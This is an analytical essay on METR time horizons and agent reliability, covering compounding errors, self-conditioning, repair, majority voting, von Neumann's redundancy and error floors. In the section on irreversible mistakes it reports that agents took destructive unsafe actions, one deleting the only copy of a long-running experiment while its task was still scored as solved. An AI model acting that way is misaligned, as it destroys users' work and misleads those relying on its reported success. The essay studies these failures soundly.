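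Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A rough correction would lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. If a model's 80% horizon were 0.20 times its 50% horizon, the correction would raise that ratio to 0.34, close to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies. The correction is highly uncertain, and METR cannot rule out that it should be zero.

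Repeated attempts at the same task give information about the failure rate that the curve does not. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding twice should therefore be half its 50% horizon. That length should be less than half the horizon if the failure rate falls during a task, and more than half if it rises.

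Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual attempts. For a typical leading model, the length for succeeding twice was 70% to 76% of the ordinary horizon, which points to a rising failure rate. No model showed a statistically clear fall. In the older of METR's two datasets, all five leading models showed a clear rise, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. Results from the newer dataset were less consistent. Three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison showed a rise. But none of the ten leading models showed one when Zhao used all pairs of attempts and only tasks that people had timed.

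The test assumes that difficulty varies equally at every task length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If the second assumption is wrong, Zhao's other explanation for the result is that the difficulty of longer tasks for agents may grow faster than the time a person needs.

Cutting errors lengthens the horizon less if the failure rate rises during a task than if it falls. If κ within tasks were 2, halving the failure rate would multiply the horizon by only 1.4, compared with 2 under a constant rate and 3.2 at a κ of 0.6. In all three cases, the horizon grows only exponentially if the failure rate halves at regular intervals.

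### Errors that lead to more errors

A more direct test is to give a model a long chain of easy steps and score each one. Sinha and colleagues built such a task from a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or use outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

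They first told models to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B (an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters), had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

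Part of the gap may exist because the first turn is unusually easy. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to repeat the number it looked up. But accuracy also kept falling over later turns. When the researchers tested the skills separately, the model made almost no errors in looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers. Keeping a running total of numbers it was given directly was harder, and its accuracy slowly fell. The full task, which combined the running total with the lookup, was hardest.

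Sinha and colleagues then tested two explanations for the falling accuracy. Models might get worse as the text they must read grows longer, or seeing their own mistakes might make them more likely to err again. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though this loss almost disappeared in very large models. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so a record full of mistakes leads it to make more.

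Letting the model reason before each answer ("thinking") removed the effect. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results instead of plausible continuations. It may also be because the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

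Thinking also let models complete many more steps within one answer. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could add more than about six numbers at 80% accuracy. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the error rate per step is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These scores date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

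Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that errors are independent, but it can only begin after an agent's first mistake, when the horizon formula already counts the task as failed. It therefore lowers the success rate only on tasks that tolerate a few errors or where the agent could otherwise have recovered. The decline in accuracy that occurs even when the record contains no mistakes is a bigger problem for the formula, because it makes a first mistake more likely as the task goes on.

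Many real tasks do allow for recovery. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another group's annotated agent failures and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. This broad category included agents that misjudged their progress or the cause of a failure.

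Newer studies of self-conditioning mostly use small or open models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six of the small models it tested became more likely to issue a command after watching that same command fail. When the researchers always took the models' most likely output, the models repeated the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the record, and the error message made little difference. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that adding errors to models' earlier answers hurt later accuracy more than correcting errors helped it.

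Experience can also make agents more robust. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later errors overall, but from 76% of those of the same type as the earlier error.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that some error rates can stay steady during a task while others rise. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records in a row. For each record it had to copy the record's code, update a counter, add two numbers and report whether the record had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and addition stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, but errors in recognising repeated records rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second.

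The failure rate rose late in the task mainly because the later steps were harder. Repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier appeared only late in the task, and the model often missed them. The model also had more old records to confuse with new ones, and wrongly reported a new record as a repeat 39 times in the second half but only once in the first. On records that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, it did no worse late in the task than early. A formula with a single per-step error rate cannot represent this change in difficulty.

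Failures were similarly uneven in a longer chain of exact steps. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls, passing exact numbers from each call to the next. With one provider hosting the model, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, and nearly half of them stopped within the first 24 calls. Those 71 included abandoned test runs, so they do not give a reliable failure rate.

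Pai and Xian found that success collapsed when they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, deleting earlier reasoning may have protected the models, but the two tasks differ in what the model needs to remember. Some failures were also too regular to be random slips. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, and no successful run did.

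### Harder tasks and longer tasks

Repeated attempts at METR's tasks raise a more basic problem for the argument. METR reported that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. Across METR's whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if only chance and the length of the task affected the outcome.

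Missing skills would explain these results better than random slips. The argument from per-step reliability is about how consistently agents avoid slips, but the time a task takes humans depends on both how many steps it has and how difficult they are. Writing custom graphics-chip code, one of METR's eight-hour tasks, takes many more steps than picking the shell script out of four file names, but it also takes expertise that the short task does not.

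The inverse relation still holds when an agent lacks some skills, as long as longer tasks just contain more subtasks from the same pool, but it fails if they also contain harder subtasks. An agent could then be almost perfect at every step it knows how to do and still fail most long tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks chosen at random, because the hardest tasks pull the average success rate down so far. A statistician who works with METR replied that he had used a similar statistical model and estimated recent AI models' 80% horizons at about twice METR's published values. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated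 task lengths as differences in difficulty.

A simple model shows what happens when difficulty sets the horizon. Suppose the share of tasks that an agent is able to solve is 1 / (1 + t/D), so that half of the tasks of length D are within its ability. On those it slips at a constant rate ε per minute, and any slip is fatal. Its success rate is then

S(t) = e^(−εt) / (1 + t/D)

Take an agent that slips on 0.05% of minutes and can solve half of all 150-minute tasks.

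| Change | Slip rate per minute | Length at which half of tasks are solvable (D) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 150 minutes | 131 minutes |
| Slips halved | 0.025% | 150 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Slips eliminated | 0 | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| D doubled | 0.05% | 300 minutes | 234 minutes |
| Slips halved and D doubled | 0.025% | 300 minutes | 262 minutes |

Halving the slip rate lengthens the horizon by 7%, and eliminating slips lengthens it by only 15%. Under the reliability argument, the first change would have doubled the horizon and the second would have made it infinite. Doubling D lengthens the horizon by 79%.

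The model also reproduces the main features of METR's data. In eight attempts at each 131-minute task, the original agent would solve 32% of the tasks every time, 22% some of the time and 47% never. If it never slipped, its 80% horizon would be exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon, the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A success curve of that shape is therefore not evidence that slips cause agents to fail on long tasks.

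Slips could explain more of GPT-5's actual failures, since a third of its tasks had mixed results. If every failure on those tasks was a slip, then without slips GPT-5 would have solved two thirds of the tasks near its horizon instead of about half, which doubles its odds of success. If its odds doubled at every length, METR's curve would give a horizon of about 5.3 hours instead of 137 minutes. That gain is large, but it is little more than one doubling of the horizon. The calculation assumes that the tasks GPT-5 never solved were beyond its ability. It may have failed some of them only because a slip was very likely, in which case better consistency would help more.

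If difficulty is the main limit, a forecast of horizons depends on how quickly agents become able to solve harder tasks. That ability could grow exponentially, or faster or slower, and we can't tell which from an agent's accuracy on steps it can already do. Once ability has grown enough, consistency becomes the limit. In the simple model, with the slip rate fixed at 0.05% per minute, the 50% horizon can't exceed about 23 hours, however large D gets.

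## What changes when agents catch and repair their mistakes

The 23-hour limit in that model exists only because every slip is fatal. Real agents often recover: a test fails, the agent reads the error message, and it rewrites the code. If an agent errs on a share ε of its steps and repairs a share c of those mistakes, only the ones it misses count against it. Its rate of unrecovered errors is ε(1 − c), and its 50% horizon becomes

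H ≈ 0.693 / (ε(1 − c))

An agent that errs on 1% of its steps has a horizon of 69 steps if it repairs none of its mistakes. The horizon rises to 693 steps if it repairs 90% of them, about 6,900 if it repairs 99%, and about 69,000 if it repairs 99.9%. In all four cases the agent makes about one mistake every hundred steps. METR scores only the final result, so the horizons it reports already reflect any repairs the agent makes.

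Improving repair makes the horizon grow faster, but the growth is still exponential. The formula multiplies ε by the miss rate, 1 − c, so if each halves every 14 months, their product falls to a quarter in that time and the horizon doubles every seven months. More generally, if the error falls as e^(−rt) and the miss rate as e^(−mt), the horizon grows as e^((r+m)t). If developers improved only accuracy at first and later began to improve repair too, the doubling time would drop once, from 14 months to seven, and stay there.

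### How often agents recover

The value of c depends on how often the agent finds a mistake before it does lasting harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 60% survive. The repair formula gives nearly the same answer. Contaminated runs are cleaned up before they fail in 25 of 30 cases, so c is 83%, the unrecovered error rate is 0.5% per step, and 61% of runs survive.

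Those numbers are invented, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery in real runs. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, which covered software engineering, computer terminal work and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

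The average combines fields with very different recovery rates. Agents recovered in 72% of the software runs but only 19% of the terminal runs. If c took these values, the horizon would be 3.6 and 1.2 times as long, respectively. The rates probably understate how often agents repair any one mistake, because a run can contain several mistakes and a single unrepaired one can make the run fail.

The difference came from the feedback agents received. In software, the agents' own reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, but failing tests exposed it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught a mistake only about one time in seven. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, most agents likewise recovered eventually from explicit errors but left out necessary steps when no error message prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running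 agents, reports that models that check their own reasoning without outside evidence do not reliably improve it and can make it worse. The share of mistakes an agent repairs therefore depends on the feedback available as well as on the model, and a horizon measured on tasks with good tests may not hold for tasks without them.

People can do much better, at least in some settings. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 1,002 failed attempts by people playing unfamiliar puzzle games, and the players recovered from 916 of them. At that rate, c would be 91% and the horizon would be about twelve times longer. But these games show the result of each action immediately, which makes mistakes easier to catch than in most jobs.

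Agents could repair more mistakes by acting on evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the run's record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Even when an agent or a tool flagged a problem, the agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned. These runs were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often agents repair mistakes in general.

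A separate checker can help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge whether each step of a run was correct, and used it to choose among several complete runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, choosing among five runs raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. If the failure rate is constant, that would nearly double the horizon. On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%, which would lengthen the horizon by about 13%.

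### Voting on every step

An agent can also stop mistakes before they take effect, by attempting each step several times and acting on the majority answer. Suppose each attempt, or vote, is right with probability p, which is above one half, and votes go wrong independently of one another. With three votes, the majority is wrong only if at least two votes are, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³. If each vote errs 1% of the time, the majority errs 0.03% of the time. For k votes, the probability of a wrong majority is at most

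e^(−2k(p − ½)²)

so it falls exponentially as the number of votes rises.

| Votes per step | Majority's error (1% per vote) | 50% horizon (steps) | Majority's error (10% per vote) | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 | 2.8% | 24 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 | 0.86% | 81 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2.0 million | 0.27% | 254 |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 57 million | 0.09% | 778 |

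To have an even chance of finishing a task of n steps, an agent needs an error of about 0.693/n per step. If k votes bring the error down to e^(−ak), where a depends only on p, then

e^(−ak) ≤ 0.693 / n

k ≥ (ln n + 0.37) / a

The number of votes per step therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, and the total number of attempts grows as n ln n. At an error rate of 1% per vote, a task a thousand times as long needs only about four more votes per step. With enough votes, a model can complete tasks of any length without lowering its error rate.

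If the number of votes stays fixed and the model does improve, the horizon again grows exponentially at a faster rate. With three votes, it is about 0.693 / (3ε²), so halving the per-step error ε quadruples the horizon. If the error halved every year, the horizon would double every six months.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

This calculation assumes that the votes are counted without error. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in work he began in 1952 and published in 1956. He wanted to know whether a machine could be reliable if all its parts fail at random, including those that correct other parts' failures.

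His method replaces each wire in a circuit with a bundle of wires that carry copies of the same signal. After each stage of the computation, the bundle passes through a layer of majority gates, which he called a restoring organ. In a simple version, each gate reads three wires chosen at random and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. If a share δ of the incoming wires is wrong and each gate gives the opposite of the correct output with probability ε, the share of wrong wires that come out is

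δ′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3δ² − 2δ³)

Suppose 10% of the wires are wrong. If gates fail 1% of the time, the share of wrong wires falls to 3.7% after one layer and 1.4% after two, and settles at about 1%. If gates fail 20% of the time, the share rises to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and approaches 50%, where the bundle carries no information. For these gates, the threshold between the two outcomes is a failure rate of one in six.

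Below a threshold error rate per gate, each layer removes more errors than it adds, so a long computation is no more error-prone than a short one, provided the bundles are thick enough. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), von Neumann showed that a circuit of N perfect gates can be replaced by one whose number of unreliable gates is proportional to N log N, and whose final output is wrong about as often as a single gate, however large N is. Above the threshold, extra copies don't help, because the restoring organ adds errors faster than it removes them.

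Language models have an easier version of the problem, since an ordinary program can count their votes almost perfectly. The result then depends on how often each vote is right. If each vote is wrong 60% of the time and all wrong votes give the same answer, a majority of nine independent votes is wrong 73% of the time, which is worse than a single vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, because it only has to be the most common one.

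### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution at once almost always failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

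The researchers split the task into single moves and made separate calls to the model for each one. Each call contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The call included no other history, so earlier confusion could not affect the answer. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

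For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were often a sign that the model was confused. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a rule that requires a lead of k votes picks the correct answer with probability

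p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The model erred on roughly one move in a thousand. Without voting, its chance of completing the puzzle would have been effectively zero. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes would have raised that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would have raised it to about 99.9%. The system made every move correctly.

The system needed at least three votes per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Few moves needed more than three, so the first three rounds accounted for nearly all the cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using such a small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. The votes on a move can run in parallel, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

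If a person took one second per move, the puzzle would take 291 hours, almost ten times as long as METR's longest task. But the puzzle lacks most of what makes METR's tasks hard. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move was the same kind of step, and a short program could have solved it. The experiment shows that an agent can carry out a known plan for a million steps using a model that makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, but it is not evidence that the agent could have found the plan.

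### Errors that every copy shares

Voting fails when the copies make the same mistake. One move in the experiment, number 10,241, took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues quote, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and took the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. More generally, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, although discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the problem.

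The same method did far worse on another puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. The models again received the strategy and voted on each move. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-piece puzzle takes only 195 moves. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 14 pieces, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

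A few hard moves explain these erratic results. The models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on some, and on those, adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé recovered part of the loss by having the model work out the next eight moves whenever its first votes disagreed, since a bad move often leads to a visible contradiction later. This raised o4-mini's success with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, and the same moves may not be hard for newer models. But if a model made the same mistake every time, its votes would agree and the extra check would not run.

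A common formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If the errors of any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then N votes are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of votes would be worth only 3.3.

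The share of steps on which the most common answer is wrong ultimately limits the horizon. If that share is one in 10,000, no amount of voting can raise the 50% horizon above about 6,900 steps. Missing skills have the same effect, because every copy of a model lacks the same skills. Voting would therefore do little for the tasks near GPT-5's horizon that it failed on every attempt.

Mixing different models should help, and Pushkin and Abbé found that their models struggled with largely different moves. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer or are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a multiple-choice test, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option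 87% of the time. Agreement is more likely on a multiple-choice test than in open-ended work because there are few wrong options, but the result also shows that many models can choose the same tempting wrong answer.

### Steps that are hard to check, divide or undo

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. A program can check whether two puzzle moves are identical, but two good database designs can differ in every detail. Another model can judge whether answers agree or which is better, but its errors can also affect the result. Rahman and colleagues found that the strongest of six leading models located the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed runs.

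The method also depends on cutting the task into small pieces. If the system votes on blocks of m steps, attempts at a block rarely agree unless all m steps are right. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that this raises the cost by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a step right. With a 1% error rate per step, voting on blocks of 100 steps costs 2.7 times as much as voting on single steps, and voting on blocks of 1,000 steps costs about 23,000 times as much. This may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from voting on whole answers, whereas letting models think before answering helped a great deal.

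Many real projects do not come divided into small steps, and working out those steps is much of the work. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to automate this, using agents that proposed ways to split a multiplication problem and voted on the proposals. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication can be split in well-known ways, so this is still far from planning a research project.

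If a share u of mistakes is irreversible, c cannot exceed 1 − u, so repair can lengthen the horizon by a factor of at most 1/u. If one mistake in 50 is irreversible, repair can lengthen it at most 50-fold. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of them irreversible. One agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the scorer still marked its task as solved. METR-style scores would also not reflect such damage unless the scorer checked for it.

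Attempts at repair can also do harm. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench test, in which agents that simply retried an action after losing its confirmation carried it out twice in 53% of trials. If the action is a payment, the agent pays twice. Voting before the agent acts avoids this problem, but it still depends on the copies not sharing the same error.

### Crossing a threshold

An agent can therefore have a very long horizon without near-perfect steps. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps and takes five independent votes on each has the same horizon as an agent that errs once in 100,000 steps without voting. A forecaster who expects very long horizons only after per-step error gets close to zero could expect them too late.

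Horizons could also jump after a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a type of step comes up regularly in long tasks, and a model gets it right 49% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts makes the model less reliable on that step. If its accuracy rises to 51%, enough votes can make the step as reliable as anyone wants, and the limit on task length disappears.

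The extra compute needed for voting would make the jump less abrupt. The table gives the average number of votes per step an agent needs for a 50% chance of finishing, based on the rule from the million-step experiment and the assumption that errors are independent.

| Accuracy of each vote | Votes per step, million-step task | Votes per step, billion-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | impossible | impossible |
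| 51% | about 17,750 | about 26,400 |
| 60% | 175 | 265 |
| 90% | 9 | 13 |
| 99% | 4 | 5 |

Just above the threshold, long tasks are possible but take an impractical amount of computation. Most of the practical gain comes as accuracy rises from 51% to 90%, far below the near-perfect range that the reliability argument is about.

Repair without voting has a similar threshold. Suppose an agent eventually notices all its mistakes, but each repair introduces g new ones on average. One mistake then leads to 1 + g + g² + … repairs. If g is 0.9, the total is ten, and the agent finishes the job slowly. If g is 1.1, the backlog grows with every round of repairs. Slightly better repairs could therefore make a large software project slow instead of impossible. Rahman and colleagues found that after a wrong step, the next step was also wrong 40% of the time in software and 58% of the time in terminal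 work, compared with 3% and 5% after a correct step. Some of this difference arises because hard tasks produce more errors in general, but the figures also exclude harm that appears more than one step later.

A jump of this kind would make the doubling time very short for a while, but growth would not stay superexponential. Past the threshold, the length of task an agent can finish depends on how many steps someone is willing to pay for. The number of model calls needed grows slightly faster than the number of steps, so if the budget of model calls doubled every year, the longest task the agent could finish would not quite double.

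## Why per-step error may stop falling above zero

Repair and voting leave some mistakes uncorrected. If the rate of uncorrected mistakes stops falling, horizons stop growing, even if everything else improves. Occasional failures don't necessarily mean an agent has reached this limit, because a per-step error floor, a success ceiling and a share of faulty tasks can look alike in test results, even though they affect horizons very differently.

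### Floors, ceilings and faulty tasks

A per-step error floor is a chance of error that remains on every step, so it caps the horizon at every success rate. A floor of 0.01% limits the 50% horizon to 6,931 steps and the 99% horizon to about 100.

A success ceiling is a chance of failure that strikes once per attempt, however short the task. An agent might misread the instructions in 0.5% of attempts, for example, and then carry out the wrong task perfectly. With a ceiling c, here 0.995, the success rate and the horizon are

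S(n) = c · (1 − ε)ⁿ

H ≈ ln(c / s) / ε

At 50% success, the numerator is 0.688 instead of 0.693, so the ceiling shortens the horizon by only 0.7%. The horizon still doubles whenever the per-step error ε halves. At 99% success, the ceiling cuts the horizon in half. At 99.9%, there is no horizon, because the agent fails one attempt in 200 even on single-step tasks.

Faulty benchmark tasks are impossible or have tests that reject correct answers. If they make up the same share u of tasks at every length, the formula for a success ceiling applies, with c = 1 − u. Even a perfect agent would fail these tasks on every attempt, but this ceiling comes from the benchmark and would not affect the agent's real work.

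The table gives the horizons, in steps, of an agent whose avoidable errors have fallen to 0.001% per step.

| Limit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69,300 | 22,300 | 1,005 | 100 |
| Per-step error floor of 0.01% | 6,300 | 2,030 | 91 | 9 |
| Success ceiling of 99.5% | 68,800 | 21,800 | 504 | none |
| 10% of tasks faulty | 58,800 | 11,800 | none | none |

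If avoidable errors fell another tenfold, the horizon of the agent with the per-step floor would grow by only about 9%, while all the other horizons in the table would grow tenfold.

Failures on short tasks don't show whether an agent has a success ceiling or a per-step error floor. Suppose an agent fails 0.5% of one-minute tasks. If it fails because it misreads the task at the start, it has a success ceiling. If the same error can occur in every minute of a longer task, it has a per-step floor, and its 50% horizon can't exceed 138 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of roughly 12 hours, so if it does fail 0.5% of one-minute tasks, either those failures don't recur throughout longer tasks or it repairs most of them.

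### Failures on easy tasks

METR reported in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices that recent models still fail some tasks that should be very easy. A few such failures can change the whole fitted curve, because METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and a failure counts heavily if the curve predicted almost certain success. In log probability, which the fit uses, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as one with a predicted rate of 50%.

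The fit reduces this penalty with a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks. A shallower curve through the same results on mid-length tasks also predicts more successes on very long ones, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to test that prediction. Failures on easy tasks therefore raise a leading model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

METR measured the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. These figures imply that the slope β rose from about 0.6 to at least 0.9 and the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks fell from about 2% to 0.3% or less. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the end of the task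 suite.

One of the alternative curves in the note multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, which caps success at 99.5%. The number was inspired by research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. METR says the exact choice was "not carefully considered", and it isn't evidence of how low agents' failure rates can go. The ceiling lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only to about 11 hours. The capped curve predicted results on held-out tasks about as well as the original curve did, so we can't tell from the data whether a ceiling exists.

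### Random variation between runs

Random sampling is one proposed cause of residual error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then draws one according to these probabilities, so an unlikely wrong token is occasionally chosen. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the program always takes the most likely token.

Agents' results can vary by chance even at temperature zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, using tasks from GAIA and from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Agents often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. One possible reason is tiny rounding differences, which depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

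The researchers score each task's consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs have the same outcome and approaches 0 as the split between success and failure gets closer to even. In the project's current results, published on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents average between 0.55 and 0.87, so two runs of the same task have different outcomes between 8% and 28% of the time.

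Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. That is a warning for anyone who deploys agents, but it is weak evidence that per-step error has a floor above zero, because their measure of reliability includes consistency, and an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The tracker's least accurate agent solves 17% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistency, while another solves 71% and scores 0.71. When an agent begins to solve tasks it used to fail every time, its error rate falls and its consistency can fall too.

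The researchers also answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept this only in the limit of perfect accuracy, which they consider far off. The argument for superexponential horizons concerns agents approaching that limit, so the inconsistency of current agents doesn't refute it.

Newer tests show that variation between runs persists in stronger models. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks in at least one of three runs but only 7 in all three. Of 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and 1 in all three runs. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents must work out what a circuit does from experiments on its pins and then rebuild it. Over two runs per task, GPT-6 Astra passed both on 5 of 18 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 6. Each model's scores on the same task differed between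 runs by an average of about 15 or 16 percentage points. With guidance about the circuit's function, the gap fell to 11 points for GPT-6 Astra and 7 for Claude Opus 5.5, so at least some of the variation depends on how much the agent knows at the start.

Random sampling sets a minimum per-step error only if wrong choices keep a fixed share of the probability, and that share can shrink indefinitely as models improve. Voting across several attempts can also remove errors that are independent between attempts.

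### Ambiguous instructions

If a request has two equally plausible readings and the agent can't ask which is right, even a perfect agent will be wrong half the time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks and found that the quality of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

Rewording a clear request can also make an agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Most leading models coped well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench offers few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search. By contrast, most models coped well when they made tools fail at random.

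If an agent interprets an ambiguous request only once, at the start, the chance of misreading it caps the agent's success rate. A long project may also leave many later decisions open, in which case ambiguity acts more like a floor on per-step error. Agents that can ask questions should be able to reduce both kinds of error. METR's tasks have clear instructions, so its horizon estimates provide little evidence about errors caused by ambiguity.

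### Faulty tests

Benchmark scores often level off for reasons unrelated to the agent. Rein called this a benchmark's "noise ceiling" in his interview with Filan. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that some tests rejected correct repairs and some task descriptions could be read in several ways when the tests accepted only one.

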